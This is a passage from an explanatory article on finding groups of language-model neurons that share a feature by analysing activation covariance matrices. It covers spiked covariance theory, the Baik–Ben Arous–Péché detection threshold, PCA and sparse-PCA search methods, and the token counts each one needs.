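# Detecting groups of neurons that share a feature from language model activation covariances

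## Neurons, features and what activation covariance records

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text before it. Interpretability research studies how these networks compute their predictions, partly by finding their *features*, the properties of the input that they represent, such as a passage being in French or mentioning a dog. Sometimes a single hidden unit, or neuron, tracks a feature. A feature may also shift the activations of several neurons at once, so that they vary together more than unrelated neurons do. The *activation covariance*, a table of how each pair of neurons varies together, reflects this shared variation. Anyone who can run text through the model and record its activations can compute it. Whether the covariance is enough to recover the groups of neurons is an open question, and researchers disagree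 about how to answer it.

### The MLP layer and its neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector per token, the *residual stream*, and passes it through a stack of blocks that each add something to it. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP uses weight matrices and a nonlinear function to turn the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a last matrix, the down projection, to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's *neurons*, and their values on a token are their *activations*. The number of neurons in the layer is p. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives p for two open models, as 10,240 for Google's Gemma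 3 4B and 14,336 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A neuron affects the rest of the network only through its column of the down projection, a vector that is the same for every input. On every token, the layer multiplies that column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that rotating the coordinates of a word embedding and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the model exactly the same. An embedding's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning. When a nonlinearity acts on each entry of a vector separately, the coordinates can no longer be rotated freely. Elhage and colleagues keep the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way.

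In early transformers the nonlinearity simply replaced negative values with zero (a ReLU), so activations were never negative. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed gated layers instead, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that now use them. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a linear part u, and has the activation

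x = φ(g) · u,

where φ is a smooth function close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. Suppose φ is the common choice g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). With g = 4 and u = 3 the activation is about 11.8; with g = 4 and u = −3 it is −11.8; with g = −4 and u = 3 the gate is nearly shut and the activation is −0.2. Strong activations can thus take either sign, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note the consequence: depending on the context, the same neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two signs about equally common among large activations, while most activations sit near zero. They count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

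### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. A simpler definition is enough for the mathematics. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text. In its description of a layer that stores features linearly, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value for the text.

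If a feature's direction has one nonzero entry, the feature belongs to a single neuron. If the direction has m nonzero entries, the feature shifts m neurons together, and those neurons are its *neuron group*. The groups of different features may overlap.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things instead of matching one feature. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

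One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features have to share them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

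A small calculation by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows why it matters that features are rarely active. One number can store two features by adding 1 when the first is active and subtracting 1 when the second is. The positive part then gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second. This readout fails only when both features are active at once and cancel. If each is independently active on a fraction q of inputs, both are active on a fraction q², or one input in 400 at q = 0.05, and the readout accounts for about 95 percent of each feature's variance. Without the nonlinear step of separating the positive and negative parts, a readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. Garg and colleagues prove a related gap for whole layers. If k features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed grows roughly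 like k when any decoding method is allowed, and nearly like k² when each feature must be readable as a weighted sum.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, whereas superposition is a claim about how many feature directions there are and how they overlap. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features and two neurons. They give each feature its own neuron, then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition by itself. Whether MLP neurons are in superposition at all is now in dispute, since *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic cases.

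Neuron groups can occur with or without superposition. Each feature in the rotated pair uses a group of two neurons, even though there are only as many features as neurons. With superposition, a layer could in principle hold far more features than neurons by giving each feature its own set of three neurons. A layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 179 billion such sets, but features whose sets share a neuron would interfere with each other.

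### One feature and the covariance it produces

To say what such a group does to the covariance, it helps to have a simple model of how the activations arise. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction q of tokens. When active, it adds an amount a to the activation of each of the m neurons in its group. Every neuron in the layer, inside the group or out, also has background noise of variance σ², independent of the feature and of the noise in every other neuron. With s equal to 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, the activation of neuron i is

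xᵢ = bᵢ + a·s + εᵢ if i is in the group, and xᵢ = bᵢ + εᵢ if it is not,

where bᵢ is the neuron's constant baseline and εᵢ its noise.

The covariance of two neurons is the average, over tokens, of the product of their deviations from their own means, so their baselines do not affect it. The mean of s is q, so s deviates from its mean by 1 − q on a fraction q of tokens and by −q on the rest. Its variance is therefore q(1−q)² + (1−q)q² = q(1−q). Two different neurons in the group share only the term a·s, so their covariance is a²q(1−q). Each neuron in the group has variance a²q(1−q) + σ², where σ² comes from its own noise. A neuron outside the group has variance σ² and zero covariance with every other neuron.

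Let v be the vector with 1/√m in the positions of the group's neurons and zero elsewhere, so that v has length one. The whole p by p covariance matrix is then

Σ = σ²·I + m·a²·q(1−q)·v·vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros off it. The factor m appears because each entry of v·vᵀ inside the group is 1/m. Mathematicians call the second term rank-one, since all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Statisticians call the added variance along v a *spike*, and its strength relative to the noise is

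θ = m·a²·q(1−q)/σ².

A feature may push some gated neurons in its group up and others down, in which case the entries of v for those pushed down are −1/√m. Pairs pushed in opposite directions then have negative covariance, and θ stays the same. The model assumes that the feature pushes a given neuron in the same direction every time. If a feature only opened the gates of two neurons, and other parts of the input set the sign of each independently, with positive and negative equally likely, the products of their activations would average out and their covariance would be zero.

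### Six neurons and one group of three

Take p = 6, put neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the group, and set σ² = 1, q = 0.2 and a = 2.5. Then a²q(1−q) = 6.25 × 0.16 = 1, and θ = 3. The covariance matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
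| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The block in the corner is easy to see because the group's neurons are numbered consecutively. In a real layer the numbering is arbitrary, so the members could be neurons 212, 4,870 and 9,003, and the table for Gemma 3 4B has about 52 million distinct entries.

Eigenvectors can be used to find the group however the neurons are numbered. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the stretching factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the activations along that direction. Multiplying the matrix above by (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives (4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0), so (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the same vector back, so its eigenvalue is 1. The same is true of every direction at right angles to (1,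 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the matrix has one eigenvalue of 4 and five of 1. They sum to 9, the total of the variances on the diagonal. The eigenvalue of 4 is σ²(1 + θ), and the nonzero entries of its eigenvector mark the three members of the group.

The matrix does not determine a and q separately. A feature active on half of all tokens with a = 2 also gives a²q(1−q) = 1, and so exactly the same table. A rare feature also leaves a weaker signal in the matrix. If a stays at 2.5 but the feature is active on only one token in a hundred, θ falls from 3 to about 0.19.

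The description above applies to the true covariance, which researchers can only estimate from n tokens. If the tokens are independent, the estimated covariance of two unrelated neurons with noise variance σ² typically differs from zero by about σ²/√n. Across thousands of neurons, these errors spread the eigenvalues that should all equal σ² over a range called the *bulk*, which can hide a weak spike.

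### Existence, membership and use

A claim to have found a neuron group can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Detection* means finding that some group exists. It requires a *null model*, which describes what the activations would look like without any groups. In the simple model above, the null is Σ = σ²·I, and an eigenvalue too large to come from noise alone is evidence against it.

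*Recovery* means finding which neurons belong to the group, and it can fail even when detection succeeds. The group of 3 neurons, each shifted by 2.5, and a group of 300, each shifted by 0.25, both have m·a² = 18.75, so for the same q and σ² both have θ = 3 and the same top eigenvalue. But the covariance between any two members is 1 in the small group and 0.01 in the large one. At n = 10,000 tokens the typical error of a covariance estimate is also 0.01, so no single pair in the large group would stand out.

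*Use* is whether the model's later computation depends on the group. Activation statistics can't establish this, because the covariance is computed from activations before the down projection, while the group's effect on the model passes through that projection. When the feature is active, the group adds *a* times the sum of its members' output vectors to the residual stream. If those vectors cancelled, the shared shift would contribute nothing downstream, but the covariance would be the same. Establishing use therefore requires examining the weights or intervening on the running model. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction in their scale of claims about features, where identifying a feature's direction and showing that a change along it affects behaviour are separate levels.

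In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and used a gradient-based score to pick out 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They chose 23 of these with informative descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name capitals of other states. Every cluster changed the top prediction except "state", although the descriptions of its six neurons fitted their role just as well. In this example, then, fitting descriptions did not guarantee that a cluster would affect the top prediction. The null result comes from one prompt, so it does not prove that the model never uses the "state" neurons.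 The clusters also span several layers, and Arora and colleagues did not find them from covariances.

There are five competing positions on whether and how to look for groups. The first is to read the eigenvalues of the covariance, treating any that rises above the bulk as a sign of a group and using its eigenvector to identify likely members. This works only for spikes stronger than the *detection threshold*. The second is to search the covariance directly for small sets of neurons that vary together, using the assumption that m is far smaller than p to find groups the leading eigenvectors miss. The third is to train a *sparse autoencoder* instead of using the covariance. This is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The fourth is to study single neurons, because its proponents think most features need no group.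 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The fifth is to read groups from the model's weights, which determine what each neuron responds to and what it writes, regardless of the text the researcher runs.

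## The case for reading groups from the eigenvalues of the covariance

On the spectral view, researchers can find neuron groups with principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. Iain Johnstone's survey *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* traces the method to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Biologists already use it for a similar purpose. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) note in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* that PCA on gene expression levels can identify collections of genes that work together.

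PCA needs no labels and no training. A researcher runs text through the model, adds up the products of each pair of activations, and computes the eigenvectors once. The researcher doesn't have to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, and the method has no random starting point, so two people who use the same text get the same answer. For a simple model of the noise, mathematicians also know exactly how strong a group must be before it shows up in the largest eigenvalue.

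### What noise alone produces

In a layer with no groups, the sample eigenvalues spread around σ² to form the bulk, whose width depends on the ratio of neurons to tokens, γ = p/n. When p and n are both large, the *Marchenko–Pastur law* gives the bulk exactly: the eigenvalues fill the range from σ²(1−√γ)² to σ²(1+√γ)². For σ² = 1, with x₋ and x₊ as the two ends of the range, their density at x is

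f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγx).

If there are more neurons than tokens, the other p − n eigenvalues are zero.

With 10,000 neurons and a million tokens, γ is 0.01 and the bulk runs from 0.81σ² to 1.21σ². The upper edge is 21 percent above σ² because the top eigenvector is the direction along which the sample happens to vary most, out of every direction in a 10,000-dimensional space. Along a direction that the researcher picks before looking at the data, a million tokens are enough to estimate the variance to within about 0.14 percent.

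A test also has to allow for the largest noise eigenvalue varying randomly around the edge of the bulk. Johnstone (2001) showed in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis* that for Gaussian noise this variation follows the Tracy–Widom law, which software can tabulate. In the example, the largest noise eigenvalue would usually land within 0.001σ² of the edge. The law describes very large matrices, but in Johnstone's simulations it was informative even with n and p as small as 5.

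### When a group separates from the bulk

Real data often have a few covariance eigenvalues well above the bulk. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) mentions a speech dataset with 162 instances of one phoneme and 256 measurements of each. Johnstone proposed the *spiked covariance model* to explain such cases. In this model, all but a few eigenvalues of the true covariance are equal. A single feature that shifts a group of neurons gives the simplest example, Σ = σ²(I + θvvᵀ), which has one spike of strength θ.

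Baik and colleagues proved that the effect of a spike on the largest sample eigenvalue changes abruptly at θ = √γ. This change is now called the *Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition*. For θ at or below √γ, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk, as it would with no group at all. For θ above √γ, it leaves the bulk and converges to

λ = σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

Their proof covers complex Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, who knew the result before its publication, proved the same limits for real data and for a broad class of non-Gaussian data. They also simulated data with twice as many samples as variables, noise variance 1, and spikes of strength 2 and 3. The bulk should end at 2.91, and the two largest eigenvalues came out as follows:

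| Data | Spike of strength 2 | Spike of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian, 1,000 variables | 3.78 | 4.59 |
| Values of ±1, 1,000 variables | 3.76 | 4.67 |
| Gaussian, 100 variables | 3.55 | 4.66 |
| Values of ±1, 100 variables | 3.62 | 4.71 |

An isolated eigenvalue shows that a group exists. To identify its members, the researcher needs the eigenvector to point close to v. The usual measure is the squared overlap, the square of the inner product between the sample eigenvector and v, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive its limit. Below the threshold it is 0, and above it

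squared overlap = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

For a fixed θ, the overlap approaches 1 only as γ approaches 0. Johnstone and Lu (2009) state the same condition in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*: the standard estimate of the leading component converges to the true component only if p/n goes to zero.

The result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also suits neuron groups because it covers rare on/off features. The Gaussian version of the spiked model assumes that the shared signal is Gaussian, but a feature that is active on one token in a thousand is zero almost all the time. Their theorem requires only the noise to be Gaussian and allows the signal to follow any fixed pattern across tokens. For an on/off feature, q is the fraction of the sampled tokens on which it is active.

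If several features have different strengths, each one above √γ produces its own isolated eigenvalue, at the position that the formula gives. So the number of isolated eigenvalues counts the detectable groups, provided there are only a few. Their positions also give the strengths, because the formula for λ can be solved for θ. With σ² = 1,

θ = ½·[λ − 1 − γ + √((λ − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)].

The researcher can put this θ into the overlap formula to judge how far to trust the eigenvector. But if two features have the same strength, the theorem gives only the plane that contains both directions.

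Readers need to check which quantity a threshold refers to. Baik and Silverstein give the threshold for the total eigenvalue 1 + θ along v, rather than for the added strength θ, so theirs is 1 + √γ. Baik and colleagues do the same but write γ² for n/p, so their threshold appears as 1 + 1/γ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a thesis that applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to language model activations, mixes the two conventions. Its covariance formula adds the spike strength to σ², but its detection condition requires a strength above σ²(1 + √γ). With 10,000 neurons and a million tokens, that condition would require an added variance of 1.1σ² when 0.1σ² is enough. It would also imply that no amount of text could reveal a spike weaker than the noise, since 1 + √γ never falls below 1. The error does not affect the thesis's compression method, which compares eigenvalues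 directly with the edge of the bulk.

### Why the threshold is √γ

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from a detail of their computations and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. Adding up the estimation errors gives a rough intuitive reason.

We set σ² = 1 and choose coordinates whose first axis is v and whose other p − 1 axes are perpendicular to it. The true variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 along every other axis, and the true covariances between axes are zero. In a sample of n tokens, the estimated covariance between v and any other axis differs from zero by about √((1+θ)/n). For a million tokens and a weak spike, that is about 0.001. Each error is negligible by itself, but there are nearly 10,000 of them, and together they form a vector of length √(γ(1+θ)), or about 0.1.

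The errors tilt the top eigenvector away from v. When the variances along two axes differ by θ and their estimated covariance is a small e, the eigenvector tilts by about e/θ. The combined tilt is therefore about √(γ(1+θ))/θ. For a weak spike, this is small when θ is much larger than √γ, but it grows to about 1 radian as θ falls to √γ. Subtracting the squared tilt from 1 gives 1 − γ(1+θ)/θ², which matches the overlap formula when γ is small.

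This argument explains the size of the threshold but not its sharpness. For that, one needs the exact condition for λ to be a sample eigenvalue above the bulk:

λ = (1 + θ)·(1 + γ·T), where T is the average of μ/(λ − μ) over the noise eigenvalues μ.

The factor 1 + θ is the variance along v. The term γ·T adds up the effect of the noise directions, each of which pushes λ upwards, more strongly the closer its own eigenvalue is to λ. This is why the isolated eigenvalue overstates the true one. For noise that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, T also satisfies

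λ = (1 + 1/T)·(1 + γ·T).

Comparing the two equations gives T = 1/θ, and substituting this into either one gives the formula for λ.

T is close to zero when λ is far above the bulk, and it grows as λ approaches the edge. It stays bounded because the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the edge, so few of them are close enough to push hard. Its largest value is 1/√γ, so the condition T = 1/θ has a solution above the bulk only if 1/θ < 1/√γ, or θ > √γ. For a weaker spike, the noise directions cannot push the eigenvalue above the bulk.

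The proof by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi is similar. For r spikes, they reduce the problem to finding where a 2r × 2r matrix stops being invertible, however many neurons and tokens there are. The same method gives a threshold for other kinds of noise, as long as the signal has no special alignment with the noise.

### Ten neurons out of ten thousand

A layer about the size of Gemma 3 4B's shows what the formulas mean in practice. Let p = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, and suppose a feature shifts m = 10 neurons on a fraction q = 0.001 of tokens. If it shifts each of them by a = 5σ, then

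θ = 10 × 25 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.25,

which is well above the threshold of 0.1. The largest eigenvalue should be about 1.30σ², against an edge of 1.21σ² that noise rarely moves by as much as 0.001σ². Chance also affects θ a little. The feature will be active on about 1,000 of the million tokens, give or take 32, so θ can easily vary by 3 percent. That is far too little to hide the group.

The squared overlap is about 0.81, which is high enough to identify the group's members clearly. Each member has an entry of about 0.28 in the sample eigenvector. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the remaining 19 percent of the eigenvector's squared length spreads evenly over the layer. A typical non-member has an entry of about 0.004, and the largest non-member entry is about 0.02. A much less accurate eigenvector would also be good enough. At a squared overlap of 0.1, the ten members would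 have entries of about 0.1, and the largest entry among the other 9,990 neurons would be about 0.04. The members of a small group can therefore be identified soon after the group crosses the threshold. In a group of 5,000 neurons, an overlap of 0.81 would give each member an entry of only about 0.013, which is close to the largest non-member entries.

If the feature shifts each neuron by only a = σ, θ falls to about 0.01 and the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk. Rearranging θ > √(p/n) gives the number of tokens needed:

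n > p/θ² ≈ pσ⁴ / (m²a⁴q²).

For this weak group, that is about 100 million tokens. The fourth power makes the size of the shift the most important quantity. Halving a multiplies the required sample by 16, whereas halving q multiplies it by 4. Reaching the threshold is also only the start. For small θ the squared overlap is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the threshold sample to the actual sample, so an overlap of 0.9 takes about ten times as many tokens as the threshold does. For groups of ten neurons in a layer of 10,000:

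| Shift a | Fraction of tokens q | θ | Tokens to reach the threshold | Tokens for a squared overlap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 160,000 | 2 million |
| 5σ | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 16 million | 160 million |
| σ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| σ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 billion | 100 billion |

Most of these samples are practical to collect. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, so text is plentiful. The researcher doesn't have to store the activations, only a running total for each pair of neurons, and these totals take up about 400 megabytes. Updating them takes at most 100 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 4 billion to run a model the size of Gemma 3 4B on that token. Processing 100 million tokens with a model of that size takes hours on one modern GPU. Only the sample in the last row of the table requires a large amount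 of computing.

Sample size therefore often does not limit the spectral method. If a group of moderate strength does not produce a visible isolated eigenvalue, a researcher can usually collect more text until one appears. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent and that all neurons have equal, unrelated noise. Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic, so a million real tokens carry less information than a million independent ones. Unequal or correlated noise moves the edge of the bulk, so a null model that ignores it will put the edge in the wrong place however much text the researcher collects.

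### Neuron covariances in a theory of learning

Being able to collect many tokens easily helps only if the covariance contains something worth finding. PIRAMID, a group at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), expects that it does. The group applies ideas from statistical physics to interpretability. According to PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, the group's teams loosely copy the division of labour in physics between theory, experiment and phenomenology.

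PIRAMID wants to describe neural networks at a level between individual parameters and overall performance, which it calls mesoscopic. The distribution of molecular velocities describes a gas at such a level, in less detail than the path of every molecule but in more detail than pressure and temperature. PIRAMID's candidates for the equivalent quantities in a network include covariances between neurons or between weights. The group expects these to track the scales that matter during training and to determine which features are relevant.

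The approach builds on mean field theory, which Dmitry and Lauren explain in *Mean field sequence*. They treat neurons somewhat like particles in a gas, where each neuron responds to a background created by all the others, and that background must equal the sum of the neurons' responses. In one demonstration, they trained a wide two-layer network, then trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each reacting only to the finished network's background. Together, these neurons had the same distribution as the original ones and computed a function with a very similar loss. They also cite Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who predict the distribution of weights in a network trained on modular addition. In these cases, a statistical description of the neurons captures what the network has learned without describing each neuron individually.

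Most theories of feature learning summarise a network by how its outputs depend on its inputs. This leaves out how the hidden layer arranges its features, including whether a feature sits in one neuron or is spread over many. PIRAMID is developing a model that includes this structure, part of which is the covariance between neurons. The aim is to explain why some networks learn robust, reusable features while others remain brittle. A planned first test is to train networks on known computations, such as Boolean circuits or modular arithmetic, and try to recover the intermediate steps from statistical summaries alone.

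This gives theorists a reason to study neuron covariances, but it is still a plan, and it does not depend on the largest eigenvalues of the activation covariance being the right quantities to examine. One of the group's results favours a different spectrum. In Google's small Gemma-3-270M model, PIRAMID compared PCA on activations with the eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures, for each pair of inputs, how similar the effects of small weight changes on the model's outputs would be. When both methods were allowed the same number of directions, the kernel's directions aligned more closely with independently defined grammar features. The comparison does not show whether those features used neuron groups, so it is stronger evidence against PCA as a general way to find features than against PCA as a way to detect groups.

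### Tests below the threshold

If θ is below √γ, the largest eigenvalue behaves as it would under noise alone, so a test that uses only this eigenvalue, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, will also detect the group 5 percent of the time. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, argue that a weak group also shifts the other eigenvalues very slightly, so it is too pessimistic to call √γ the fundamental limit of detection from eigenvalues, as some researchers have. When σ² is known, their test uses these shifts by adding up the logarithms of the distances between each sample eigenvalue and the point σ²(1+θ)(1+γ/θ), which is where an isolated eigenvalue would be if the formula still held.

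Their formulas give the highest chance of detection that any test based on the eigenvalues can achieve. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the values are:

| θ as a fraction of √γ | Largest eigenvalue only | Best test, σ² known | Best test, σ² unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 40% | 33% |

Onatski and colleagues describe detection with high probability as "quite possible" close to the threshold, but by their formula, even with σ² known, the chance of detection reaches 90 percent only when θ is within about two parts in a hundred million of √γ. Collecting more text is far more effective, since a group at 0.9 of the threshold reaches it with 23 percent more tokens. A successful test below the threshold would still not identify any of the group's members, because the top eigenvector there has no overlap with v.

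All these limits assume that the researcher knows nothing about v. In that case, no test can reliably detect a spike below √γ. Perry and colleagues studied cases where the researcher knows something about the entries of v. Suppose the feature shifts every neuron in the layer by the same amount, some up and some down. Knowing this does not lower the detection limit, which remains √γ for every possible test, but it does improve the estimate of v above that limit, where other algorithms are usually more accurate than PCA.

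The result is different when most entries of v are zero. Perry and colleagues consider spikes in which each entry is nonzero with probability ρ, and the nonzero entries have equal size and random signs. Such a spike closely resembles a neuron group with m = ρp members. If ρ is small enough, a test that tries every possible group and looks for the largest sample variance can succeed below √γ. For any fixed ρ, this advantage disappears when θ is large. But a large θ is near the threshold only when there are fewer tokens than neurons, and language model researchers can easily have a hundred times more tokens than neurons.

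Perry and colleagues prove a condition for this exhaustive test that gives a rough estimate of how much it could improve on PCA. For small θ, the test works once θ exceeds about 2√(ln N/n), where N is the number of candidate groups, counting each choice of signs separately. With ten members among 10,000 neurons and a million tokens, this threshold is about 0.018, compared with 0.1 for the largest eigenvalue. The weak group with a = σ would need about 3.4 million tokens instead of 100 million. So the covariance can contain enough information to detect small groups that fall below PCA's threshold of √γ. But N is about 3 × 10³⁶, too many candidates to test individually, so achieving this improvement would require a much faster search.

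## The case for searching the covariance for small groups

PCA has a high detection threshold because it allows for a group lying along any direction in the space of activations. If a feature shifts only ten neurons out of 10,000, its direction v has only ten nonzero entries, which rules out almost all of those directions. Supporters of a direct search think that using only the eigenvalues wastes this information. For the weak group of ten neurons, with a = σ and q = 0.001, testing every possible group would take far fewer tokens than PCA but an impossible amount of computing. Methods that look for a leading direction with few nonzero entries are called *sparse PCA*, and the fast ones achieve part of the saving in tokens.

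### From single variances to pairs

*Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (Deshpande and Montanari, 2013) describes the simplest algorithm, Johnstone and Lu's *diagonal thresholding*. It keeps the variables with the largest sample variances, sets the rest of the covariance matrix to zero, and computes the leading eigenvector of what remains. This can work because a feature adds a²q(1−q) to the variance of every neuron in its group.

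*High-dimensional analysis of semidefinite relaxations for sparse principal components* (Amini and Wainwright, 2008) proves that, for a fixed spike strength θ, the method finds exactly the right members once n exceeds a constant times m² log(p − m), and fails when n is below a smaller constant times the same quantity. PCA needs n of order p, so the method needs far fewer samples when m is far below √p. In the paper's simulations, with θ = 3 and five values of p between 100 and 1,200, the curves of success rate against n/(m² log(p − m)) coincided.

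Diagonal thresholding has a serious weakness when applied to neurons. The weak group raises its members' variances by only 0.1 percent, so ranking neurons by variance works only if the noise variances of all 10,000 neurons agree to within about 0.1 percent. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) points out more generally that the method can fail when the largest variances do not belong to the sparse direction.

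Covariances between different neurons avoid this problem, since two unrelated neurons have zero covariance whatever their variances are. Dividing each covariance by the two neurons' standard deviations gives their correlation, which puts all pairs on the same scale. The researcher can then look for pairs whose correlation is too large to be due to chance.

With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 million pairs, so some chance correlations will be large. A single one is typically about 1/√n. For Gaussian noise, the probability that it exceeds z times this size falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). With about p²/2 pairs, the largest should therefore have e^(z²/2) near p², which puts it at about

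√(4 ln p / n).

For p = 10,000 this is 6.07/√n. It is a reasonable cutoff, because noise alone would push at least one pair past it only about 6 percent of the time.

Two members of the weak group have a correlation of about 0.001, which reaches the cutoff at about 37 million tokens. In general the requirement is

n > 4 ln p · σ⁴ / (a⁴q²),

which does not contain m. More members do not make any single pair easier to see. The largest eigenvalue, by contrast, combines the contributions of all the members, so its requirement of pσ⁴/(m²a⁴q²) falls with the square of the group's size. The two are equal when m = √(p/(4 ln p)), or about 16 neurons. Below that size the pairwise test needs fewer tokens, and above it PCA does. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, like those of Llama 3.1 8B, the crossover is at about 19. The table gives the number of tokens needed for groups of different sizes, all with a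 = σ and q = 0.001.

| Members m | Largest eigenvalue | Every pair | Every possible group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 37 million | 12 million |
| 10 | 100 million | 37 million | 3.4 million |
| 16 | 39 million | 37 million | 2 million |
| 30 | 11 million | 37 million | 1 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 37 million | 250,000 |

Testing every possible group (last column) is infeasible for most group sizes. But a computer can test every group of the smallest size, three neurons, because there are only about 170 billion of them.

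At 37 million tokens, the average member pair is right at the cutoff, so about half the pairs pass. In a group of ten, about 22 of the 45 pairs pass, which gives each member four or five links. A neuron outside the group will almost never have any, so this is enough to identify the group. A group of three has only three pairs, and one time in eight none of them would pass. At 70 million tokens, about 99 percent of member pairs would pass.

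These figures assume that the feature shifts every member equally. A pairwise test detects an uneven group more easily. If the feature shifts one neuron by 5σ and the other nine by σ, the strong neuron's covariance with each of the others is five times as large as theirs with one another. The pairwise test can then detect the strong neuron's covariances from about 1.5 million tokens, while PCA would need about 9 million. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses such a neuron. It picks the variable with the largest variance, ranks the others by the size of their covariance with it, and computes the leading eigenvector from only the top-ranked variables. The first step still depends on the strong neuron's variance standing out from that of neurons that are merely noisy.

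### Pooling weak pairs

The pairwise test is applied to each pair separately. If a neuron's correlations with nine others all fell just short of the cutoff, the test would discard all nine, although together they would be strong evidence. *Covariance thresholding* uses a lower cutoff and then combines the correlations that pass it using an eigenvector.

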